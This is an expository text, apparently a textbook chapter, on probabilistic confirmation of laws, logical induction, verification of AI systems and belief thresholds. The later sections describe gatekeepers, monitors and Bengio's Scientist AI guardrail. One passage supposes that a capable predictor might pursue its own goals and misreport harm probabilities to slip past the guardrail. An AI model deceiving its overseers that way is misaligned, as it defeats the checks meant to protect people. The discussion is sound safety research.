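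In the 1960s, the logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed instead to divide the probability first among lists of the *kinds* of thing that exist, and only then among individuals. For the newcomer, there are two kinds of leak, sounding and silent, so the possible lists are "only sounding", "only silent" and "both". Suppose each list gets one third, and within "both" she uses the uniform rates. After 20 alarms, "only silent" is ruled out, and the law has probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3 × 1/21), or about 0.95.

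The number of lists grows quickly with more properties. If leaks are also large or small, there are four kinds and 15 non-empty lists. As the log grows, the probability concentrates on the shortest list that includes every kind seen so far. A second parameter in Hintikka's system sets how strongly the initial probabilities favour long lists. As that parameter goes to infinity, Carnap's zero probability for general laws returns. Hintikka therefore showed that the zero comes from the choice of initial probabilities, not from probability theory itself.

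### Gaifman's condition

Calculations like these assume that a law about endlessly many leaks is exactly as probable as the limit of its finite runs. This is Gaifman's condition. If every object has a name from the list c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, it reads

P(∀x φ(x)) = the limit of P(φ(c₁) and … and φ(cₙ)) as n grows,

which is the counterpart for "for all" of the condition on "there exists" in his extension theorem.

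The condition cuts both ways. It forces the zero when the runs shrink to nothing, but it also guarantees learning when they don't. Since a law entails its instances,

P(law | first n instances) = P(law) / P(first n instances).

If the law has a prior probability above zero and the denominator falls to P(law), the ratio rises to 1. Without Gaifman's condition, the denominator may level off above P(law), which keeps the ratio below 1. Suppose the newcomer gives 0.1 to the law, 0.2 to the possibility that every numbered leak sets off the alarm but some unnumbered leak doesn't, and the remaining 0.7 to the uniform rates. The law then has probability 0.30 after 20 favourable cases and never rises above one third, because no entry in the log can be evidence against an exception that has no number.

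Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, extend this reasoning to every law expressible in higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as objects. They consider worlds in which any two different properties differ on some named object. They prove that a prior allows the probability of every general law that holds in some such world to rise arbitrarily close to 1 if and only if the prior meets Gaifman's condition and initially gives positive probability to every sentence true in some such world. They name the second condition after Antoine Augustin Cournot, the nineteenth-century mathematician who held that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen.

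They also construct a prior that meets both conditions:

1. List all the sentences that are true in at least one world where names suffice.
2. For the i-th sentence on the list, pick one such world.
3. Give that world the weight 1 / (i × (i + 1)), that is, 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. These weights sum to 1.

Every sentence on the list then has a probability at least as large as the weight of its own world. Under this prior, the probability of "all ravens are black" approaches 1 as we observe more ravens and all of them are black.

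The second condition can't cover every consistent sentence. Suppose a is the only name in the language, and consider the sentence "pump a leaks, and some pump doesn't". It is consistent, but true only in worlds with an unnamed pump. Under Gaifman's condition, "some pump doesn't leak" can't be more probable than "a doesn't leak", so the full sentence must have probability zero. A modeller has to give up either Gaifman's condition or a positive probability for such sentences.

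Nobody can compute this prior. Step 1 requires testing whether a sentence is true in some world of the right kind, and Hutter and colleagues point out that no algorithm can always decide this. In 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved the stronger result that no computation can even approach such a prior by revising its answers for ever. The weights are also arbitrary at any finite stage. A law at position 1,000 on the list may start with a probability of about one in a million. If the rest of the probability behaved like the uniform prior, the law would need about a million favourable cases to reach even odds.

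### Is it all in the prior?

The newcomer reached 0.7 instead of 0 because she gave the law a probability of 0.1 before looking at the log. Critics object that her answer came almost entirely from this prior and very little from the evidence, much as the answer to Chapman's puzzle about snarks depended on which rates the modeller allowed. The objection has some mathematical force, because there are uncountably many endless sequences of sounding and silent alarms, and a probability model can give positive probability to only countably many of them. Any prior that can confirm a law must therefore single out some sequences to receive positive probability. Karl Popper went further and argued that the correct probability for a universal law in an infinite universe is zero.

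The best reply is that a prior of zero isn't neutral either, because it gives the law's negation probability one. The newcomer with only uniform rates is certain that some leak will one day pass in silence, and no log, however long, can change her mind. Hutter and colleagues make the same point about ravens. If a prior treats each raven's colour as an independent coin flip, it is certain from the start that a non-black raven exists. By contrast, evidence can raise or lower a prior of 0.1 or 0.001. It also brings people with different priors closer together. In the table, priors that differ by a factor of 100 lead to 0.909 and 0.999 after 10,000 cases.

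But this agreement has a limit, because evidence can only separate laws that disagree about observed cases. Consider the rival law "the alarm sounds at the first 1,000 leaks and never again", which is similar to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue". Suppose the newcomer gives it probability 0.05, the original law 0.1 and the uniform rates 0.85. After 20 alarms the original law has probability 0.525 and the rival 0.2625. The ratio is still two to one, and it will stay there until leak 1,001, because both laws predict every alarm before then with certainty. Until then, the laws' relative probability depends only on the prior, which probability theory doesn't supply.

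### Sentences that the axioms have already settled

General laws in mathematics raise a further difficulty. The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It states that infinitely many special points of a function closely connected to the distribution of the prime numbers all lie on one line. Computers had checked trillions of these points without finding an exception, and many mathematicians were confident that none existed.

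On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he said he found "working with Claude" (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof runs to 17 million lines in the proof language Lean (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The next day, a group of independent mathematicians used several proof-checkers to confirm that every step is valid.

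A mathematician might have a credence of 0.9 in a hypothesis a month before it is proved from axioms she accepts. Valid arguments preserve certainty, so any probability model that gives those axioms probability 1 must also give the hypothesis probability 1. Her credence of 0.9 is therefore incoherent, while a colleague's credence of 1 is not, even if it was an unfounded guess.

Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience, and it follows from the rules of probability. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example. Let D be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If D is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies D, and a sentence can't be more probable than one it implies, so anyone who obeys the rules must be as sure of D as of 1 + 1 = 2.

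They distinguish two kinds of ignorance about what a known computer will print. A person may not know the input, which perhaps came from a coin toss, or she may know the input and the program but not have worked out the result. She can remove the second kind by thought alone, but the first requires observation. The previous sections gave many examples of the second kind. When a model counter fails to finish, for instance, the model already determines the alarm's probability, but nobody knows it.

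Conditioning doesn't help either. To learn from the proof, the mathematician would have to condition on "this proof is valid", but that is also a matter of logic, so an ideal model already gave it probability 1. The same difficulty arises in science. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein showed that general relativity explains it. Physicists took his result as strong support for the theory, but a perfect Bayesian would have learned nothing from it, because they would already have known what the theory implied.

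### Coherence for people who are still thinking

A reasoner with limited ability to calculate can reasonably give some credence to a sentence that is false in every possible world, such as "1,000,001 is prime". About one number in 14 of that size is prime, so a sensible first credence is 0.07. The number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and among numbers that pass this test the share of primes is (1/14) / (1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5), or 0.27. Finding that no prime up to 13 divides it raises the credence to 0.38, and finding that no prime up to 97 does raises it to 0.60. The reasoner then finds that 101 × 9,901 = 1,000,001, and the credence falls to 0.

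In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed allowing such credences by tying coherence to what a person knows instead of to what logic implies. Something is possible for her if she doesn't know it to be false, and she may know p, and know that p implies q, without having inferred q. On this view the mathematician's 0.9 was acceptable, but since she knew that the Riemann hypothesis implies the Lindelöf hypothesis, a weaker claim about the same function, her credence in the Lindelöf hypothesis had to be at least 0.9. Learning a new proof may then change her credences without any new observation.

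Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) takes a related approach. A reasoner works with a limited stock of sentences at a time and treats a combination of them as impossible only if she can refute it with the effort available. If the stock is "1,000,001 is prime" and "101 divides 1,000,001", she sees at once that both can't be true, so her credences may sum to at most 1, as 0.60 and 0.01 do. Once she divides and finds no remainder, she rules out the world where the number is prime. Her probabilities depend on the context, since a larger stock or more effort may force her to revise them.

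Both proposals explain why the mathematician wasn't irrational, but neither goes far in explaining why 0.9 was a better probability than 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues make this objection to Hacking, because relaxing the rules until somebody proves an implication doesn't determine what the probabilities should be before then.

### A market in sentences

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the shorter version of the logical induction paper, presents logical induction as a partial solution to the problem. Like de Finetti, it treats credences as betting prices, but it limits who may bet.

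Every day the reasoner sets a price for each sentence, and anyone may buy or sell shares at that price. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true. A slow process also publishes theorems, for instance by listing on day n every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

A trader is a strategy for deciding each day what to buy and sell, based on the prices so far. Its computing time on day n must be at most polynomial in n. The method values a trader's holdings in every world that agrees with the theorems published so far and respects "and", "or" and "not". Some of these worlds contain contradictions that nobody has found yet, so the method does not require logical omniscience.

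A trader *exploits* the market if, across all days and all those worlds, its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents for ever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and it gains 50 cents every day after that. A trader can also profit without any share paying out. If the axioms imply "A or B" but settle neither A nor B, ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 and are together worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

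A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this criterion for any computable process of publishing theorems. Each day the algorithm merges a growing number of traders into one and looks for prices at which this merged trader can't profit.

Such prices exist because a trader's orders must change continuously with the price. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or above, it would trade at every price. A trader that must shift gradually from buying to selling near 50 cents makes no trade at some price in between.

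### What the market guarantees in the limit

Every price converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high forever. The limiting prices are coherent, meaning that theorems have price 1, refutable sentences have price 0, and the rest follow the rules of probability over the worlds where the axioms hold.

Slower methods can also bring the probability of every provable sentence to 1 eventually, for example by assigning 0 to every sentence and switching to 1 when a proof appears. Logical induction's more interesting guarantee concerns patterns. Suppose an efficient program lists theorems endlessly, one a day, and their proofs grow extremely long. The probability assigned to the n-th theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even though its proof may not appear until much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's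 unproved formulas to start trusting the next one.

When no efficient trader can find a pattern in a sequence of sentences, their prices converge to the frequency of true ones. If the late digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "the n-th digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents for large n, then moves to $0 or $1 when somebody computes the digit. The prices are also calibrated if the frequency of true sentences converges, but it may not. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit. A price of 50 cents is right for every sentence, yet a billion sentences in a row may turn out true.

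Garrabrant and colleagues found 17 properties in the earlier literature that people had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed the method to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten more follow. This is their main evidence that the criterion captures something about good reasoning.

The method does not satisfy Gaifman's condition on general laws. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms neither prove nor refute this. The market comes to price each instance, "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n", close to $1. The law that covers all inputs has a limiting price strictly between $0 and $1, because the axioms don't settle it.

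No algorithm can fix this. If limiting prices were coherent and met Gaifman's condition, they would be 1 for every true statement that a calculation can check, then for every true "for all" statement built from these, and so on up through any number of quantifiers. The market would then converge on all the truths of arithmetic, which no computation can do, even if it can revise its answers forever. Hutter and colleagues keep Gaifman's condition and give up computability, while Garrabrant and colleagues do the reverse.

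### What it doesn't say about any particular day

All these guarantees concern the long run. A price "approaches" its proper value if it eventually stays within any given distance of it, but the theorems include no limit on how long this takes. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market meets the criterion. A market that meets it would still do so if every price on the first billion days were replaced with 50 cents.

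The criterion therefore doesn't settle whether the mathematician's 0.9 was reasonable in October 2026. The price of the Riemann hypothesis must converge to 1, since it has a proof, but on any one day the criterion would have allowed 0.1 just as well. Practical advice would need a bound on how long the learning takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues say their bounds are poor. They describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing time, and it can't choose which questions are worth thinking about.

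*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, addresses the missing link to decisions. It considers agents that face one decision after another, including bets on remote digits of π and games against other agents. Roughly, the theory requires an agent to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones whose predictions of high reward prove accurate. Such agents learn to value a bet on unpredictable digits at its average payoff, though this guarantee, too, holds only in the long run.

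Others start from the kind of estimate used in the search for a factor of 1,000,001. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu study the practice of treating two quantities as independent until somebody finds a connection. Mathematicians reason this way when they estimate how many primes of a certain form there should be. Christiano and colleagues want a *heuristic estimator*, a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and some arguments about it and returns a best guess that further arguments can revise. It would provide a way to judge a credence by the arguments available at the time, which the market's long-run guarantees don't provide. They list the properties such a procedure should have, show that no existing candidate has them all, and leave open whether any procedure can accept the sound arguments without also accepting spurious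 ones.

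## Requiring a property to hold in every world, or with a stated probability

The newcomer with the log wanted to know how probable a general law was. An engineer who has to approve the machine room starts from the other end. She writes down what must hold, decides how surely it must hold, and checks that the room complies. Suppose her requirement φ is "pumps a and b don't leak on the same day". It can have three strengths:

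| Strength | Formula | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| True in every allowed world | for all w in W, φ is true at w | A proof from the rules, or a search through all the worlds |
| Probable under one distribution | P(φ) ≥ 1 − ε | A calculation or enough samples, and a reason to trust P |
| Probable under every distribution in a set 𝒫 | for all P in 𝒫, P(φ) ≥ 1 − ε | A lower bound that covers the whole set, and a reason to think the true distribution is in it |

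Here W is the set of worlds that satisfy the hard constraints, and ε is the probability of failure that the engineer will tolerate.

Both pumps leak in one allowed world, so φ isn't true in every world, however improbable that world is. If the leaks are independent with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, φ has probability 0.94 and meets the requirement for ε = 0.1. If the engineer knows only the two probabilities, she has to consider the distribution in which b leaks only when a does, where φ has probability 0.8 and the requirement fails. The wiring rule meets all three requirements, because a sentence that is true in every allowed world has probability 1 under every distribution over those worlds.

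When a world is an endless run of days, a property can have probability 1 without holding in every world. If pump a leaks each day independently with probability 0.3, the probability that it eventually leaks is 1, but a run in which it never leaks is still an allowed world.

Tests can support a claim about one distribution, though they take a lot of data. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggest that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still pass this test 37 per cent of the time. Ruling out that rate at the usual 5 per cent level takes about three million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the result may stop holding if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively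 around them.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes safe policy improvement, a method that requires a guarantee to hold across a set of distributions. It keeps every model of the environment that fits the data so far, and changes an agent's behaviour only if the change is certified as an improvement under all of them.

### Each step, or every step

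The general's two missile defence plans differed only in whether "for all" stood outside the probability or inside it. The same difference matters for anything that runs for many steps. Let Safe(t) mean that nothing goes wrong at step t, and let t range over 1,000 steps:

Per step: ∀t (P(Safe(t)) ≥ 0.999)

Whole run: P(∀t Safe(t)) ≥ 0.999

If the steps are independent, the per-step requirement allows the probability of a run without failure to be as low as 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which leaves a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. The whole-run requirement limits that chance to 0.1 per cent. Without independence, the per-step requirement guarantees even less. A system that always fails at exactly one step, chosen at random, satisfies it and fails in every run.

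To get the whole-run guarantee from per-step figures alone, the engineer needs a failure probability of at most one in a million at each step, because the chance of any failure is at most the sum of the chances at each step. If the steps are independent and the run never ends, any fixed failure rate above zero is too high.

A similar gap shows up in practice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying AI agents' plans, highlights a study in which intercepting most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably make the completed tasks safe.

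### Checking a chain and certifying an endless run

Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability that a run satisfies a requirement about time. The usual model is a Markov chain, a list of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. Here is a chain for a pump that technicians can patch, or replace with a sealed pump that never leaks:

| Today | Dry tomorrow | Leaking tomorrow | Sealed tomorrow | Flooded tomorrow |
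|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaking | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Sealed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flooded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The requirement is "the room never floods". Let d be the probability that the room eventually floods if the pump starts dry, and l the same probability if it starts leaking. Then d = 0.7d + 0.3l and l = 0.6d + 0.1, so both are 0.25, and the requirement holds with probability 0.75. Programs such as PRISM and Storm do this calculation for much larger chains.

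A certificate proves a bound without solving the equations. It gives each state a number, here 0.3 for dry, 0.3 for leaking, 0 for sealed and 1 for flooded. No number can be negative, the bad state must have at least 1, and the average of tomorrow's number must never exceed today's. The average is 0.3 from a dry pump and 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 from a leaking one, so it never rises above its starting value of 0.3, however long the run. Since the flooded state has the number 1 and no number is negative, the average is at least the probability of flooding, so that probability is at most 0.3.

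The bound is looser than the exact 0.25, but the same certificate proves the requirement, with ε = 0.3, for every chain in which the patch succeeds with probability at most 0.6 and the flood comes with probability at most 0.12, whatever the rate of leaks.

Certificates are most useful for programs with infinitely many states, because nobody can write an equation for each state. *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses them to verify omega-regular properties of probabilistic programs whose loops may never stop. A finite automaton can check such a property, for example "somebody tests the alarm again and again" or "from some day on, no pump leaks", on an endless run by tracking which of the automaton's states recur forever. The method writes the certificate as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and a solver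 looks for coefficients that meet the certificate's conditions.

It also bounds the conditional probability that a run has one property over time given that it has another, whereas ordinary inference for probabilistic programs covers only the final state. One test concerned the probability that a variable stays at 1 throughout a run, given that a counter eventually becomes positive. Simulation gave 0.40, and the certified bounds were 0.26 and 0.71. The programs were small, and one property took eight hours.

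The method splits a property into something that must stop happening and something that must keep happening, bounds the probability of each, and multiplies the bounds. This is valid if the two are independent, but can otherwise overstate the probability. If each had probability 0.5 and they never occurred together, the product would be 0.25 and the true probability 0. The sum of the two lower bounds minus 1 is always a valid lower bound. Rounding in the solver can also make a certificate invalid. For a property with a simulated probability of 0.5, one run returned a "certified" lower bound of 0.508. Users should therefore recheck the conditions in exact arithmetic, which is much easier than finding the certificate.

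### Correct proofs that mislead

A proof covers only the worlds in the model. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that has learned its surroundings mostly from the main corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, so the verifier can prove that the robot never collides with anything. But forklifts use the shortcut, and the model doesn't include them. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark routes with too little data as uncertified.

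A requirement can also hold because its condition never arises, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. If a modeller types 0 instead of 0.3 for the probability of a leak, "if a pump leaks, the alarm sounds" is true in every world with positive probability, even when the model leaves out the wire. A rare condition has nearly the same effect, as with the burglary and the earthquake. The engineer can guard against this by requiring a high probability of the alarm *given* a leak, and by having the checker produce an example run in which a pump leaks.

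Finally, the language used to state a requirement may be unable to express something that matters. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a confidentiality rule that requires a program to publish the same sequence of values whichever of two secrets it receives. The rule ignores timing, so a program that publishes "done" at noon for one secret and at one o'clock for the other obeys it, even though anyone who checks the time can tell which secret the program received.

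*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that when software translates English requirements into formal ones, the results are usually well formed but often don't mean the same thing as the English, so a proof about them gives false assurance.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI systems to supply quantitative guarantees, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Their "guaranteed safe" design has three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a probability bound showing that the outputs meet the specification according to the model. The AI can be a black box. Nobody can model people accurately, so the world model may list a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the specification must hold for all of them.

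They assume that the world model covers every effect relevant to the specification, preferably by allowing too many possibilities rather than too few. They also assume that somebody can write the specification, which they concede is hard for a general-purpose system. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, and "harm" has borderline cases.

Critics have concentrated on the world model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that the proofs will be about simplified models, not the physical world. For example, engineers had a guarantee that the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, an often-cited success, was free of certain faults, but no guarantee that the landing would succeed or that the computer would not short-circuit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says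 that the approach only moves the problem, because someone must show that the world model matches reality.

Supporters answer that a model doesn't have to be exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that "the temperature stays below 50" can be true even if nobody knows the temperature. The post also proposes monitors that compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a cautious backup system if the two diverge. The verifier then only has to look a few steps ahead and show that the backup could still recover. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

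The reply deals with the demand for exactness better than with the forklifts. A monitor catches only departures in quantities that it measures, and may catch them too late. Caution also weakens the guarantee, as it did when the pumps' figure fell from 0.94 to 0.8. Dalrymple and colleagues do show how to include doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that is 0.37 again. This bound requires the probability of error at each step to be at most ε given that the model has been right so far. Without that condition, the bound is 1 − nε, which here is zero.

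Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme along these lines, Safeguarded AI, since 2024. In November 2025 it dropped the phase that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. Nora Ammann writes in the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that £18 million has gone to verification tools instead. She also thinks timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and now starts with cybersecurity, where Dickson's objection is weakest because the thing to verify is mostly software.

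### Safe programs that no rulebook certifies

A verifier has limits even with a perfect world model. Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reads a program written by an AI and decides whether it may run. A rulebook is a finite set of rules, and each of its verdicts must come with a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. The theorem covers three requirements: never perform a forbidden action, never let the published output depend on a secret, and always answer eventually. A rulebook can identify every program that performs a forbidden action, because a run of the program up to that action is a certificate, but no rulebook can certify every program that never performs one. For the other two requirements, no rulebook can cover all the compliant programs or all the violators.

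The proof uses the halting problem again, this time with a program that performs the forbidden action if the computation it simulates ever stops. A rulebook that certified every safe program would confirm every computation that never stops, and no procedure can do that. For example, a program could search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. It would pass every practical test, because no such number exists below 4 × 10¹⁸.

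The theorem assumes that programs can run for ever with unlimited memory. With a time limit, every question can be answered, but a checker that is never wrong must run for about the whole limit on some programs. One such program runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. The result also concerns the worst case, and the difficulty rarely arose in simulations of 2.2 million random programs.

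It doesn't refute guaranteed safe AI, because a gatekeeper doesn't have to approve every safe program. The gatekeeper can refuse any program it can't certify, although this means turning away some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle shows that to do this it needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse.

### A predictor that withholds dangerous answers

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, has since put forward a design called Scientist AI, which relies on an estimated probability of harm instead of a proof about each output. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a neural network on statements that are each true or false, with the aim of matching the Bayesian posterior, the probability of any statement given all the data. Ordinary language models are some way from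 that target because they often assign inconsistent probabilities to linked statements.

Most of the training text would take the form "this person wrote that X", so the network learns that somebody made a claim without learning that the claim is true. X itself becomes a separate statement, whose probability the network has to infer.

A guardrail uses the same predictor to decide which answers to release. It compares the log-odds of a specified harm if the system gives its answer with the log-odds if it stays silent. If the predicted probabilities of harm are 0.01 and 0.001 respectively, the log-odds differ by 2.3, so with a limit of 1 the system would withhold the answer.

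The main theorem concerns predictors that would be dangerous even behind the guardrail, because they underestimate harm at the crucial moments:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group with about the same training error, before training makes some predictors more likely than others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. This bound applies to a probability over training runs. The definition of "dangerous" involves a second probability, because a predictor is dangerous when its chance of harm exceeds a threshold.

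Bengio and colleagues assume that training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, and that nobody has chosen the data or the prior to steer the result. The theorem uses the posterior probability of harm, which may not match the facts. If nothing in the data suggests that a new molecule is toxic, an honest predictor gives it a low probability of harm, and the guardrail lets it through. The theorem does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents built around the predictor.

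The most serious worry is that a capable network could develop goals of its own and report low probabilities of harm whenever that served them. Bengio and colleagues reply that this would take coordinated errors across many questions, which are rare and which nothing in the training rewards. The network also has to justify its estimates with intermediate statements that it scores for truth, which makes consistent deception harder to sustain. They concede that this check might miss beliefs the network can't put into words.

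Rarity alone is little reassurance, because accurate predictors are also extremely rare before training, and training still finds them. The argument avoids this problem by comparing predictors with equal error, so it depends on C staying small. The paper gives reasons to expect a small C but does not measure it.

There is also a practical objection, which Robert Wiblin raised when introducing an interview with Bengio. He said that people want agents and Scientist AI isn't one. According to Wiblin, Bengio now believes that the same predictor can drive a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The theorem doesn't cover such agents, so it doesn't support that belief.

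*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about an earlier version of the proposal, adds that an honest answer to "how can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent to do it. The guardrail is supposed to catch such an answer, but will only do so if the predictor's data already show why building the agent would be dangerous.

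## From probabilities to beliefs one can reason with

Bengio's guardrail has to turn probabilities into a yes or no, and people often do the same. A shift leader who believes there is a 0.97 probability that pump a is dry writes "pump a is dry" in the handover note, and the next shift plans its work around that sentence.

Plain sentences are useful because people can deduce things from them. A mechanic who accepts "pump a is dry" and "if pump a is dry, its valve can stay open" can leave the valve open without calculating any probabilities. The full probabilities for fifty pumps could require a number for each of a quadrillion patterns of leaks, while a note on whether each pump is dry needs only fifty short sentences. In *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, Lin and Kelly (2012) count not having to consult the probabilities constantly as one of the best reasons to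 accept sentences at all. The philosopher Gilbert Harman went further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, arguing that people have very few explicit degrees of belief and that only explicit attitudes can take part in reasoning.

### The threshold rule and closure

The simplest way to get from probabilities to beliefs is to set a threshold t and say that it is rational to believe a sentence exactly when its probability is at least t. The philosopher Richard Foley named this the *Lockean thesis*, after some remarks by John Locke. The threshold has to be above 1/2, or someone could rationally believe both a sentence and its negation. Beyond that, Silva (2024) points out in *The Lockean Thesis* that philosophers agree on little about where the threshold lies or whether it is the same in every situation.

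*Closure* is the requirement to believe whatever follows from your beliefs taken together. The threshold rule guarantees this for anything that follows from a single belief, because a sentence is at least as probable as any sentence that implies it. The rule can fail when beliefs are joined with "and". If the leaks are independent and the threshold is 0.6, the shift leader believes "a is dry" (0.7) and "b is dry" (0.8) but not "both are dry" (0.56).

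Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, shows that this gap leads to a contradiction. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket loses with probability 0.999, so someone with a threshold of 0.99 should believe of each ticket that it will lose. By closure, she should then believe that all 1,000 tickets will lose, although she is certain that one will win. The same contradiction arises for any threshold t below 1 if the lottery has at least 1 / (1 − t) tickets, which is 100 for t = 0.99 and 10,000 for t = 0.9999.

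*The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief* (Hawthorne and Bovens, 1999) uses versions of the paradox to measure how belief relates to confidence. If someone starts to believe "this ticket will lose" only when a fair lottery reaches 100 tickets, their threshold for belief is about 0.99. Psychological experiments also suggest a high threshold. When people answered the same if–then problems both as deductions and as judgments of probability, applying a threshold to their probability judgments could reproduce their deductions only if the threshold was very high.

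*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) gives a more everyday case. Authors often admit in a preface that their book must contain mistakes. An author who means this believes every statement in the book and also believes that at least one is false. Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims, each with probability 0.99. They are all true with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366, so under closure the author would have to believe that the book is free of errors when it probably isn't. In a book of 459 such claims, "there is at least one error" also reaches probability 0.99, so the author believes it too, and the author's beliefs contradict each other. Unlike the lottery tickets, which can't all lose, the claims could all be true. The author expects a mistake because readers found some in earlier books.

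Makinson's tentative answer was that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not. He conceded the unwelcome consequence that the author must change some belief to become fully rational, though nothing in the story indicates which one.

### How uncertainty adds up

A theorem that Patrick Suppes proved in 1966, and that the philosopher Ernest Adams built into a logic of uncertain premises, gives the exact price of a deduction. Define the uncertainty of a sentence as U = 1 − P. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only in worlds where at least one premise is false, so its uncertainty is at most the sum of theirs:

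U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + … + U(premise n).

The table shows the probability that this guarantees for the conclusion.

| Number of premises | Each premise at 0.99 | Each premise at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

So a short argument from nearly certain premises has a nearly certain conclusion, however the premises depend on each other. A long argument has no such guarantee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the bound can't be tightened in general. If the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, some probability model makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum of the premises' uncertainties. This happens in the lottery, where 1,000 uncertainties of 0.001 add up to 1 and "every ticket loses" is certainly false. In the preface, the conclusion's uncertainty is below the sum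 only because the claims are independent.

Premises that back each other up add less to the bound on a conclusion's uncertainty. Suppose a technician concludes "the siren has power, and at least one gauge works" from three premises: the siren has power (uncertainty 0.01), gauge 1 works (0.02) and gauge 2 works (0.02). Summing the uncertainties gives a bound of 0.05. But the conclusion still holds if only one gauge fails, and a sharper version of the theorem weights each premise by how much the argument needs it. The siren premise gets full weight and each gauge premise gets half, which lowers the bound to 0.03. A premise that the argument doesn't need has weight zero.

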